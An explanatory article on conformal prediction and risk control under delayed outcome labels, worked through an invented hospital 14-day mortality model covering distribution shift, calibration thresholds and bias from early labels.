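# Conformal prediction and distribution-free risk control with delayed outcome labels

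## What changes when a model's outcomes are known only later?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a predictive model to produce a set of answers, with a guarantee that the set contains the true one with a probability the user picks in advance, such as 90%. Conformal risk control extends this guarantee to other kinds of error. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) defines it as keeping the expected loss at or below a level the user sets. Statisticians call such methods distribution-free. As Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the guarantee assumes nothing about the form of the data's distribution or the quality of the model. If the model is poor, the guarantee still holds, but the sets are larger, sometimes too large to be useful.

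These methods need past cases with recorded true outcomes. For many deployed models, those outcomes arrive late. Prati and de Faria's *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) mentions loan defaults that come months after the lending decision, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that evaluators of payment fraud models commonly wait 120 days or more. Meanwhile, the model keeps making predictions, and the conditions that produced the old outcomes may change.

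### One patient, followed for two weeks

The running example is an invented hospital whose model predicts whether each new patient will die within 14 days. The model takes the patient's age, laboratory results and diagnoses and returns a score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, say 0.30, the model flags the patient and a senior doctor reviews the case.

Suppose a patient scores 0.42 on 1 March and the model flags them. If the patient dies on 5 March, the hospital learns that day that the flag was right. If the patient lives, the hospital cannot record "survived" until 15 March, when the full 14 days have passed. The true answer for a case is called its outcome label, and the time between the prediction and the label's arrival is called the label delay.

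| Running case | |
|---|---|
| New patients per day | 100 |
| Share who die within 14 days | 10% |
| Labelled past patients available | 1,000 |
| Error rate at launch | 8% |
| Harmful change | a rise of more than 5 percentage points, to above 13% |

Suppose five of the eight daily mistakes are survivors whom the model flagged and three are deaths it missed. The model then flags 12 patients a day, of whom seven die. Its error rate is only modestly better than that of a model that never flagged anybody, which would be wrong about 10 patients in 100.

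Early labels mislead because the hospital learns of deaths before it can confirm survivals. Suppose that ten of the hundred patients admitted on 1 March will die within the outcome window, and five of them have died by 8 March. The hospital then has five labels for that day's patients, all of them deaths. If the model misses 30% of deaths, and misses early and late deaths equally often, the expected error rate among the labelled patients is 30%. The true rate across all hundred patients is 8%, which includes wrongly flagged survivors who have no labels yet. Prati and de Faria describe how, when the delay depends on the label, the labels that have arrived over-represent the class confirmed first. The simplest remedy is to use only a matured cohort, a group of past patients for whom the whole outcome window has passed, so that every label is known. This always excludes the last 14 days' admissions,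 about 1,400 patients.

Real hospitals can wait longer for labels than the prediction window. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to build a model similar to the invented one. Every 24 hours, it predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. The label did not capture deaths after discharge. They retrained the model using data from the previous 60 days, to allow for delays in acquiring and reporting labels on top of the 14-day window.

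In clinics, the model's own recommendation may also alter the outcome, as *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out. Waiting longer for labels does not solve this problem. If the senior doctor's review saves a patient who would otherwise have died, the label is "survived" and a correct warning is recorded as a mistake. The running case assumes that every label arrives by day 14 and that the flags do not change who dies.

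### Loss, risk and the labelled past

A loss is the cost of one prediction given its label, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Risk is the expected loss, which Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, write as

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where f is the model, X the inputs, Y the outcome label and ℓ the loss. With the simple loss, risk is just the error rate, 8% at launch. A hospital that minds missed deaths more than needless reviews could charge 1 for a missed death and 0.2 for a wrongly flagged survivor. The same model would then have a risk of (3 × 1 + 5 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.04.

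If the loss for one patient had no upper limit, a single rare case could outweigh everything in the records. No finite number of labels would then bound the average loss without further assumptions about how rare such cases are.

Risk is an average over future patients, so a real hospital can only estimate it. Eighty errors among 1,000 labelled patients give an estimate of 8%, with a margin of error. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran a simulation with 1,000 labelled cases and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, as in the running case. Their upper confidence bound on the launch risk was about 2.5 points above the measured value. The arithmetic below uses 8% as the true rate.

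The calibration set is the set of labelled cases that a user uses to choose the threshold. The model must not have been trained on these cases, because it can fit its training cases far better than new ones. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) suggest a moderate number of cases, such as 500, and say that such fresh cases allow "an honest appraisal" of the model's performance.

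That appraisal carries over to the next patient only if the data from the old patients and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable variables need not be independent. If you draw two patient files at random from a drawer without putting the first one back, the second draw depends on the first, since it cannot be the same file, yet either order of the two files is equally likely.

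For the hospital, exchangeability means that if somebody shuffled the 1,000 calibration patients together with tomorrow's patient, nothing in the statistics would distinguish the new one. Barring ties, the new patient's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,001, and conformal methods use that fact to set their thresholds. "Distribution-free" means that the patients may follow any distribution, but past and future patients usually have to follow the same one. A calibration set from a quiet summer and a patient from a bad winter break this condition. Label delay makes such a break more likely, because even the most recent patients with complete labels date from two weeks earlier.

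### Three ways for the data to change

A shift is a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) classifies shifts by which distribution changes: the inputs, P(X); the outcomes, P(Y); or the outcomes given the inputs, P(Y|X).

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but patients with the same inputs keep the same chance of dying. Suppose the model errs on 4% of younger patients and 14% of older ones, and older patients make up 40% of admissions, which gives the 8% overall error rate. If a nursing home opens nearby and the older share rises to 70%, the overall error rate rises to 11%, even though the rate within each age group hasn't changed.

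Under label shift, also called prior shift, the share of patients with each outcome changes, but the mix of patient characteristics within each outcome group stays the same. For example, if a wave of influenza raises deaths from 10 to 15 in every 100 patients, the model still misses three in ten deaths and wrongly flags five in ninety survivors. Per 100 patients, that makes 4.5 missed deaths and about 4.7 false alarms, an error rate of 9.2%.

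Concept shift is a change in how outcomes depend on inputs. For example, a new drug might save six of the seven flagged patients who used to die each day. Admissions look the same and the model flags the same 12 people, but 11 of those flags are now wrong instead of five, and the error rate rises from 8% to 14%. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives a similar example, in which a model trained on COVID-19 patients from before vaccination would dangerously overestimate the risk of death once most people were vaccinated.

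The three kinds of shift can overlap. Suppose patients with a certain profile had a 30% risk of death when 10% of all patients died. If label shift raises the overall share to 15%, Bayes' rule puts the risk for that same profile at about 40%, so P(Y|X) has changed too. The defining feature of label shift is that P(X|Y), the make-up of each outcome group, stays fixed. Podkopaev and Ramdas doubt that real changes fit neatly into one kind. An epidemic changes how many people have a disease, and mutations and partly effective vaccines can change its symptoms at the same time.

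Sometimes the main change is in record-keeping. Fernández-Narro and colleagues studied 239,246 admissions at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. During that period, the hospital switched to a newer international system of diagnosis codes. The death rate stayed stable, so there was no label shift, but the mix of codes changed, and so did the link between particular codes and death. Models trained on data from before or after the switch generally did worse on data from the other period.

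A shift is harmful if it raises the model's risk beyond tolerance, and benign otherwise. For the hospital, the limit is 8% + 5% = 13%, so the nursing home (11%) and influenza (9.2%) shifts are benign and the drug shift (14%) is harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that alarms should depend on whether a shift is harmful rather than whether it is a covariate or label shift, because needless alarms cause delay and expense.

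Both kinds of shift occur in hospital data. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 14-day mortality on data from before 2018 and ran it on later half-years, with little or no loss of performance. When they trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in other age groups, performance clearly fell. Subasri and colleagues studied hospitals in Toronto, two of which switched to a more sensitive version of troponin, a test for heart damage, and found no resulting shift in the data. At another of the hospitals, changes in how many patients received two other blood tests shifted the data, and their model became worse at ranking respiratory patients by risk of death.

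Whether a change is benign depends on the chosen loss. If the influenza wave tripled the deaths to 30 in 100, the running case's error rate would be 12.9%, still within the tolerance, but the model would miss nine deaths a day instead of three. A hospital that finds this unacceptable needs a loss that gives missed deaths more weight.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

A model false positive is a case that the model flags but whose true outcome is negative. The hospital has five a day. A monitor is separate software that tracks the model and alerts the staff when something seems to have changed. A false alarm is an alert from the monitor when the condition it tests for does not hold.

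Papers do not use "false positive" and "false alarm" consistently. Nguyen and colleagues use "false positive rate" for how often their monitor raises an alert without cause, while Prati and de Faria at one point call a classifier's false positives "false alarms". The model's false positives are counted over patients, and the monitor's false alarms over tests. In 30 days the hospital sees 3,000 patients, and the model produces about 150 false positives. A monitor that runs one test a day, each with a 5% false alarm rate, runs 30 tests in that time and has an expected 1.5 false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead limit the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm, however long it runs. A limit on either the monitor's false alarm rate or this probability implies nothing about the model's false positives.

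Whether an alarm is false also depends on what the monitor tests. If a monitor compares new inputs with old ones and alerts the staff when the nursing home patients arrive, the alarm is correct by that test because the inputs did change. The staff may still consider it a false alarm, because they find that the error rate is still within tolerance.

### What the hospital does with its labels

After deployment, the hospital uses labels to set the threshold and to check the model. It sets the threshold by choosing, from labelled cases, the cut-off that keeps its chosen risk below a limit, and it can choose again as new labels come in. It also compares past predictions with outcomes to see whether the risk is still within tolerance. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring practice, separates checks on performance, which have to wait for labels, from checks on whether the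 inputs still match those of the development phase, which can run without them.

Delay affects both recalibration and checking. If the hospital recalibrates on its 1,000 most recent fully labelled patients, those patients were admitted 14 to 23 days ago, and the new threshold suits the patients of that time. Checking takes even longer. If the new drug arrives on 1 June, the first full day of labels that reflects it is complete on 15 June, after 1,400 more patients and about 84 more errors than the launch rate would have produced. Even then, 14 errors among 100 patients is weak evidence of a change, since an unchanged model has a day at least that bad about once in five weeks by chance. The hospital has to wait for more days of complete labels.

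Subasri and colleagues conclude that monitoring has to work without mortality labels, because timely ones are difficult to get. That could work for the nursing home, because the inputs change on the day the patients arrive. The drug doesn't change the inputs, so its effect can be detected only from the labels.

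## Why do conformal prediction and risk control need labelled data?

Conformal methods choose a threshold by measuring how badly a model did on past cases, which requires knowing their outcomes. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, divides the labelled cases into a training set and a calibration set.

### How labels become a prediction set

For each possible answer, the method computes a conformal score, which is high when the answer fits the model's output poorly. Angelopoulos and Bates use one minus the probability the model assigns to the answer. The patient of 1 March had a model score of 0.42. If the hospital reads that as a 42% chance of death, the conformal score is 0.58 for "dies" and 0.42 for "survives".

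The hospital then takes four steps:

1. For each of the 1,000 calibration patients, compute the conformal score of what actually happened.
2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest.
3. Find the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration patients and α is the error rate the hospital accepts. For 95% coverage, 1,001 × 0.95 = 950.95, so the threshold is the 951st score.
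4. For a new patient, try each possible answer and keep those whose conformal score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the 951st score is 0.72. A new patient's set then includes "dies" if the model's score is at least 0.28, and "survives" if it is at most 0.72. The patient with 0.42 gets both answers, a patient with 0.05 gets only "survives", and a patient with 0.90 gets only "dies".

Step 1 requires labels. A past patient with a model score of 0.42 contributes 0.58 to the ranking if they died and 0.42 if they lived, so the hospital cannot place that patient in the ranking until it knows which happened. Step 4 doesn't need the new patient's outcome, because it tries both possible outcomes.

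The coverage guarantee follows from symmetry. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a proof that pools the 1,000 calibration scores with the new patient's score, computed for that patient's true outcome, and ignores which score belongs to which patient. If the patients are exchangeable, each of the 1,001 scores is equally likely to be the new patient's, so the new patient's score is among the 951 lowest with probability 951/1,001, or just over 95%. When it is, it is no higher than the 951st-lowest calibration score, so the set contains the true outcome.

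This is also why the formula uses n + 1. If the hospital used the 950th score because 950 is 95% of 1,000, coverage would be 950/1,001, slightly below 95%. With fewer than 19 calibration patients, the formula gives a rank larger than the number of scores, so the method has to return both answers for every patient.

The guarantee averages over all patients. In the example, 49 calibration patients have scores above 0.72. Suppose 29 of them died and 20 lived. The sets then leave out the true outcome for 29% of patients who die but only 2% of those who survive. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in real data on images and on recognising human actions, where coverage was good overall but failed severely in some classes. A hospital can avoid it by calibrating on deaths and survivors separately,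 which requires labels to tell the two groups apart.

### Conformal risk control

The hospital doesn't actually give its doctors sets of answers. It flags patients, and it wants to miss few deaths without flagging too many survivors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the conformal method to losses like these. The user has a setting λ, where a larger λ is more cautious, and picks the smallest λ for which

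n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Here R̂(λ) is the average loss on the n calibration cases, B is the largest possible loss and α is the limit. The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next case is at most α.

To limit missed deaths to 10%, the hospital uses only the 100 calibration patients who died. The loss is 1 if the model fails to flag a patient and 0 if it flags them, so B = 1. With k misses among the 100, the condition becomes (k + 1)/101 ≤ 0.10. Conformal risk control therefore permits at most nine misses, since nine give 10/101, or 9.9%, and ten give 11/101, or 10.9%. The model misses 30 at the current threshold of 0.30, so the hospital has to lower the threshold until only nine of the 100 patients score below it, say to 0.11.

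The extra 1 in k + 1 means the hospital counts the next patient as a miss in advance. The proof compares this procedure with an imaginary one in which the hospital already knows the next patient's loss and chooses the threshold so that the average loss over all 101 patients is at most 10%. By symmetry, the next patient's expected loss would then equal that average. In the real procedure, the hospital doesn't know the next loss and assumes the worst possible value, so its threshold is at least as cautious and the expected loss is no higher.

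The last step requires the monotone-loss condition, meaning that more caution never increases the loss. Missed deaths satisfy it because lowering the threshold can turn a miss into a flag but can't create a new miss.

Model false positives also meet this requirement, but in the other direction, because raising the threshold never adds one. To keep them below 20% of survivors, the hospital uses the 900 calibration patients who lived and requires (k + 1)/901 ≤ 0.20, where k is the number of false positives. This allows up to 179 false positives, since 180/901 is just under 20% and 181/901 is just over. If the new threshold of 0.11 flags 150 of the 900, it meets both limits. On a typical day the hospital would miss about one death instead of three, but it would flag 15 survivors instead of five, and the senior doctor would have about 24 cases to review instead of 12.

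The limit on average loss is fairly tight. If the losses vary smoothly enough with λ and the cases are independent, the expected loss is also at least α − 2B/(n + 1), which is 8% for the 100 deaths. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested conformal risk control on images of the gut, using a model that marks the pixels belonging to a polyp. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits of the data. The share missed averaged 9.87% across the splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, which is large enough to put many single splits above 10%.

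### Average guarantees and high-probability guarantees

That spread matters because the hospital has only one calibration set, whereas the expected loss averages over all the sets it might have collected, including unlucky ones. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) likewise notes that the guarantee of split conformal prediction fixes only the mean coverage, while the lower tail of the coverage distribution determines how often an unfavourable calibration sample occurs.

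The size of that tail is known. Angelopoulos and colleagues show in their textbook that when the cases are independent and no scores tie, coverage for a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. If a threshold misses nine of 100 calibration deaths, the true miss rate has a mean of 9.9% and a standard deviation of about 3 points. It exceeds 10% for about 45% of calibration sets and 15% for about 5%.

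A hospital that finds this too risky can ask for a different guarantee. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) require that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the true risk is at most α. Their method computes an upper confidence bound on the risk at each setting. It then picks the least cautious setting where the bound is below α, both at that setting and at every more cautious one. This method also needs a monotone loss.

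For losses of 0 or 1, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound. If the true miss rate were 10%, the hospital would see four or fewer misses among 100 deaths 2.4% of the time, and five or fewer 5.8% of the time. At 95% confidence, it can therefore accept four misses but not five. By the same calculation, it can accept up to 159 false positives among the 900 survivors.

| | Conformal risk control | 95% binomial bound |
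|---|---|---|
| Misses permitted among 100 deaths (limit 10%) | 9 | 4 |
| Chance that the true miss rate is above 10% | about 45% | about 2% |
| False positives permitted among 900 survivors (limit 20%) | 179 | 159 |
| Chance that the true false positive rate is above 20% | about 49% | about 4% |

The choice of bound also affects which limits the hospital can certify. Bates and colleagues describe a simpler bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality, that adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the measured rate. With 100 deaths and 95% confidence, this adds about 12 percentage points, so the hospital could not certify a 10% limit even if its threshold missed none of the deaths.

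The stronger guarantee requires the hospital to review more patients. To miss only four of the 100 deaths, it might have to lower the threshold to 0.06 and flag 210 of the 900 survivors. That would break the limit on false positives, so no threshold would meet both limits. More labels would help. With 1,000 deaths, the binomial bound allows 84 misses and conformal risk control allows 99, so the gap is much smaller as a share of deaths. But the hospital needs 100 days of admissions to see 1,000 deaths, and by then the oldest labels may describe a different population.

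The high-probability guarantee also needs independent cases, whereas exchangeable cases are enough for the average guarantee. Suppose a hospital has the files of 101 patients who died and draws 100 at random for calibration. The remaining file is equally likely to be any of the 101, so the average guarantee covers it. But the 100 drawn files determine which file is left, so given that calibration set, the probability of missing the last patient is either 0 or 1.

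Neither method so far can control the model's plain error rate, because lowering the threshold catches more deaths but also flags more survivors, so the total number of errors can rise or fall. The failure can be severe. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a non-monotone loss for which their procedure's expected loss can be made arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever limit is set on it.

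Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, removed the monotone condition by treating the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate threshold, the user tests the hypothesis that its risk is above α, then corrects for running many tests so that the chance of wrongly approving even one threshold is at most δ. The user can choose any approved threshold, even after looking at the same data.

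Suppose the hospital wants 95% confidence that the model's error rate is below 10%, the rate of a model that never flags anybody. At a threshold of 0.30, the model made 80 errors on the 1,000 patients. If its true error rate were 10%, it would make 80 or fewer errors about 1.8% of the time, so the p-value is 0.018. If the hospital tests ten thresholds and divides the 5% equally among them, each needs a p-value of at most 0.005, so 0.30 fails. The hospital can instead fix the order of the thresholds in advance, without looking at the calibration data, and test them one at a time until one fails. Each test can then use the full 5%, so 0.30 passes if it is tested first.

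### Two worlds with the same inputs

All these guarantees apply to patients who resemble the labelled ones. If the population may have changed since those patients were seen, the hospital needs further assumptions to make up for the missing labels with the new patients' inputs, which it has straight away. There is a simple argument for this.

Suppose the model's error rate in June is 8% if nothing has changed and 14% if the hospital has introduced the new drug. The drug doesn't change the inputs, so a method that uses only the old labelled data and the new inputs receives the same data in both cases. Even if the method is randomized, it gives the same answers with the same probabilities.

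Suppose the method reports an upper bound on the error rate that is correct at least 95% of the time in the drug world. The bound must then be 14% or more at least 95% of the time in the unchanged world too, where the true rate is 8%. The inputs also can't rule out a world in which every flagged patient lives and every other patient dies. The error rate there is 100%, so only a bound of 100% is certain to hold in every world. Likewise, a monitor that raises an alert 5% of the time in the unchanged world raises one 5% of the time in the drug world.

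The reason is visible if the error rate is written as

R = E[P(Y ≠ f(X) | X)].

New inputs improve the estimate of how often each kind of patient occurs. They give no information about how likely the model is to be wrong about each kind, because that probability depends on outcomes.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result. If the classifier can be any function, its accuracy on new data is identifiable only when the old labelled data, the new inputs and the assumptions together determine P(Y|X) for the new data. Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible predictor. The same problem arises in improving the model. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) describes a case in which a learner must decide which of two features to rely on in the new data. The two possibilities differ only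 in how the new data are labelled, so no amount of old labelled data and new inputs can show which feature to use.

Prediction sets are slightly different, because a label-free method can always make them valid by including every possible answer. But without labels, valid sets can be larger than necessary and so less useful. Han and colleagues compare two worlds that differ in one region of the inputs. For the hospital, this region could be a group of patients whom the model considers very safe. Nobody in the group dies in the first world, but some do in the second. A method that covers deaths in both worlds has to include "dies" in many of this group's sets, which is unnecessary in the first world. They prove that the expected set size must exceed the best possible by a fixed amount, however many new inputs the method sees.

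These are worst-case results, so a label-free estimate can still be good. Garg and colleagues themselves propose one, Average Thresholded Confidence. It finds a confidence level where the share of old cases below it equals the old error rate, then uses the share of new cases below that level as the estimate of the new error rate. Across several image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. For the hospital after the new drug, though, its estimate would still be 8%, because the model's confidence hasn't changed. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) argues that anyone who uses such an estimator because it did well in experiments implicitly assumes that the conditions behind its success will hold for future shifts.

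### Assumptions that let old labels count

A guarantee without labels therefore needs an assumption that rules out some possible data distributions. Han and colleagues list covariate shift, label shift and a limit on how far the new distribution can be from the old one. Estimators like that of Garg and colleagues assume a stable relationship between confidence and accuracy.

| Assumption | What has to hold | A change that breaks it |
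|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Patients with the same inputs keep the same chance of dying | The new drug |
| Label shift | The mix of patients among deaths, and among survivors, stays the same | The nursing home |
| Limited shift | The new distribution stays within a stated distance of the old | Any larger change |
| Stable confidence | The model's confidence still predicts how often it is right | The new drug |

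A limit on the distance is the least specific of these, and its guarantee can be weak. *Conformal Risk Control* shows that the expected loss is at most α plus B times the sum of the distances between each calibration case and the new one. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. With 100 deaths for calibration, a distance of 0.001 for each raises the limit from 10% to 20%.

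Tibshirani and colleagues showed that conformal prediction remains valid under covariate shift if each calibration case gets a weight equal to the new frequency of its inputs divided by the old frequency. In the nursing home example, the share of older patients rises from 40% to 70%, so each older calibration patient gets a weight of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 and each younger one gets 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

We can check these weights using the model's 80 errors among the 1,000 patients. It was wrong about 24 of the 600 younger patients and 56 of the 400 older ones, so the weighted error rate is (24 × 0.5 + 56 × 1.75)/1,000 = 11%, which is the true rate after the nursing home opens.

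For prediction sets, the hospital sorts the conformal scores as before but adds up weights instead of counting patients. Suppose 14 of the 49 scores above 0.72 belong to younger patients and 35 to older ones. Their combined weight is 14 × 0.5 + 35 × 1.75 = 68.25 out of 1,000, so the old threshold would leave out the true outcome for about 6.8% of the new patients instead of 5%. The weighted method raises the threshold until the weights of the scores above it, plus the new patient's own weight, make up at most 5% of the total.

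The proof uses the same symmetry argument, except that the 1,001 scores are no longer equally likely to be the new patient's. An older patient's score is 3.5 times as likely to be the new one as a younger patient's, and the weights match those odds exactly.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90% coverage. They resampled the test data to create a covariate shift and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases, and the weighted version covered 90.8% using the true weights. In practice, nobody knows the true weights, so the researchers also estimated them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which needs no outcomes. Coverage with the estimated weights was 91.0%.

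Weighting reduces precision because the result depends more heavily on fewer patients. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the hospital, that is 1,000²/1,375, or about 727 patients instead of 1,000. The method also requires every kind of new patient to have appeared among the old ones. If the hospital had never admitted children before, it would have no scores to reweight for them.

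The new inputs supply the weights, but the conformal scores still come from the 1,000 old labels. Those labels are useful only if older patients from the nursing home die at the same rate as earlier older patients with the same records. Suppose the residents are frailer in ways the records leave out, and the model errs on 20% of them instead of 14%. If the other admissions keep their old mix, residents make up half of all patients and the overall error rate is 14%, so the shift is now harmful. The hospital's weighted estimate is still 11%, because the inputs, and therefore the weights, are the same as before.

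Under label shift, the weights depend on the outcome instead. If influenza raises the share of deaths from 10% to 15%, each calibration patient who died gets a weight of 1.5 and each survivor about 0.94. The hospital can't observe the new share of deaths yet, but it can calculate it from the share of patients the model flags. The model flags 70% of deaths and 5.6% of survivors, so if it now flags 15.2% of all patients, the share of deaths must be 15%.

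That calculation is right only if the change is a label shift. Suppose the hospital sees only that the flagged share has risen from 12% to 15.2%. Under label shift, the model misses 4.5 deaths per 100 patients and wrongly flags 4.7 survivors. Under covariate shift, where a flagged patient has the same chance of dying as before, it misses 2.9 deaths and wrongly flags 6.3 survivors. The total error rate happens to be almost the same, but the number of missed deaths is over 50% higher under label shift. Garg and colleagues give an example with a continuous input in which the two assumptions imply different error rates for every classifier. A method that is correct under one assumption is wrong under the other, and the hospital can't tell from the data which one applies.

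Unlabelled data can sometimes show that an assumption is false. Label shift implies that the new inputs are a mixture, in some proportion, of inputs from earlier patients who died and earlier patients who survived. If no proportion fits, the hospital can reject label shift. A good fit doesn't confirm it, because the outcomes could have changed without changing the inputs. Covariate shift is even harder to reject, since it allows any new mix of the old kinds of patients.

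Outside knowledge can make an assumption about the shift reasonable. A hospital that knows about the influenza wave has some grounds for assuming label shift, and one that has just introduced a drug has grounds for doubting covariate shift. Without such knowledge, the hospital needs outcomes from the new period. Some methods avoid assumptions about the shift by correcting the threshold each time labels arrive, but they guarantee only the long-run average. Han and colleagues propose labelling a sample of the new cases and calibrating each outcome class on it. For two classes, with 90% coverage in each and 95% confidence overall, their method needs at least 42 labelled cases per class to return anything more useful than a set containing every answer. The hospital sees ten deaths a day, so it would admit enough patients in about five days and then wait another 14 days for their labels.

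## When can late labels serve as a calibration set?

Every morning, the hospital can recalibrate on its latest matured cohort, the 1,000 patients admitted 14 to 23 days earlier. If those patients and today's are exchangeable, the same guarantees on coverage and missed deaths hold, however far apart the admissions were.

The delay only postpones calibration. The hospital needs ten days to admit 1,000 patients and another 14 to learn the last of their outcomes, so its first threshold is ready on day 24. From then on, it is 1,400 labels behind. After 100 days, it has 8,600 complete cases instead of the 10,000 it would have without the delay, which makes its margins of error about 8% wider.

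### Slow teachers and lazy teachers

More than 20 years ago, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues worked out how much delay conformal prediction can tolerate. They studied a predictor that handles one case at a time. If it receives each true label before making its next prediction, and breaks ties between scores at random, its errors are independent and each occurs with exactly the chosen probability ε.

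Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, point out that such immediate feedback is rarely practical. If somebody at a mail-sorting centre supplied the correct postcode for every envelope straight away, the centre wouldn't need a program to read the postcodes. They therefore consider "slow teachers", who give the answers late, and "lazy teachers", who give them for only some cases.

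Number the predictions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let n₁, n₂, … be the steps at which a label arrives. Nouretdinov and Vovk (2003), in *Criterion of calibration for Transductive Confidence Machine with limited feedback*, assume independent cases from one distribution. They prove that the share of errors is guaranteed to converge to ε if and only if

nₖ / nₖ₋₁ → 1.

In other words, the wait for the next label must become negligible compared with the time already elapsed. The hospital meets this condition because each label arrives about 1,400 patients late, so the ratio of successive label times is roughly (k + 1,400)/(k + 1,399), which approaches 1 as k grows. A lazy teacher who labels every tenth case also meets it, as does one who gives labels only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, but one who gives them at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does not, because the ratio stays at 2.

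The proof compares the real predictor with an imaginary "ghost" that receives the same labelled cases in the same order, but without delay. The ghost's errors are independent and occur at rate ε. Given the same labels, the two predictors have the same chance of error on the next case, but the real predictor's chance stays fixed until another label arrives. If the waits between labels keep growing in proportion to the elapsed time, one unrepresentative set of labels can largely determine the real predictor's average error rate.

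Nouretdinov and Vovk construct an example from fair coin flips, with ε = 5%. Their predictor's error rate is about 10% if the labelled flips so far include an odd number of heads, and zero if the number is even. If labels are given only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each new label determines the error rate for as many predictions as came before it, so the average error rate never settles at 5%.

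Even when the condition holds, this is a weaker form of validity. The share of errors converges to ε in probability, meaning the chance that it differs from ε by more than any given margin shrinks towards zero, but the theorem doesn't give a number of days by which that chance is small. The errors also stop being independent, as *On-line predictive linear regression* notes. All 100 of today's patients get a threshold from the same cohort, so an unlucky cohort raises the error rate for all of them.

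The theorem also assumes that the schedule is fixed, so a label's arrival time can't depend on its value. A hospital meets this condition if it releases every label on day 14, but not if it uses each death as soon as it happens.

### The bias in early labels

Early labels include too many deaths, because survivals take the full 14 days to confirm. Suppose the hospital wants fresher data and calibrates on every known outcome among patients admitted in the last 15 days. Only the oldest day's admissions have complete outcomes, with 10 deaths and 90 survivors. Of the other 1,400 patients, 140 will die. If deaths are spread evenly over the 14 days, the hospital already knows about 65 of those deaths, but it can't yet confirm any survivals in this group.

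Its calibration set then has 75 deaths and 90 survivors. The model misses 30% of the deaths and wrongly flags five survivors, so the measured error rate is 27.5/165, or 16.7%. That is above the hospital's 13% limit, although neither the patients nor the model has changed.

| Patients used | Deaths | Survivors | Share who died | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes, last 15 days | 75 | 90 | 45% | 16.7% |
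| Known outcomes, last 24 days | 165 | 900 | 15% | 9.3% |
| Matured cohort, admitted 14 to 23 days ago | 100 | 900 | 10% | 8.0% |

Adding patients who were admitted earlier reduces the bias, but waiting for the full outcome window to pass removes it. Inclusion in the matured cohort depends only on admission date, so deaths and survivors appear in their true proportions.

Selecting patients by label date instead is less reliable. In a stable period it gives the right mix, because each day's labels are about 10 deaths and 90 survivals. But if admissions doubled a week ago, today's labels are about 15 deaths, most of them among patients admitted since the increase, and 90 survivals among patients admitted before it. Deaths then make up 14% of the labels instead of 10%, even though each patient's risk has not changed.

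Calibrating on deaths alone doesn't remove the bias either, because quick deaths may be easier to predict than slow ones. Suppose the model misses 20% of deaths in the first week and 40% in the second, so the average is still 30%. Of the 65 early labels, about 50 are first-week deaths, so the measured miss rate is only 25%. The hospital would then choose a threshold at which the model misses too many deaths.

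Advertising data show a similar pattern. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) studied models that predict whether someone who clicks an advert will later buy something. The fastest group of buyers made up 25.8% of the purchases visible in the data but 21.4% of all purchases. The slower cases were probably harder to predict.

Early labels caused confusion at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. NEJM Journal Watch describes a study of New York patients that led to headlines of nearly 90% mortality on ventilators. Of 1,151 ventilated patients, 24.5% had died, 3.3% had gone home, and 72.2% were still in hospital, so deaths were 88% of the known outcomes. The study was later clarified and corrected.

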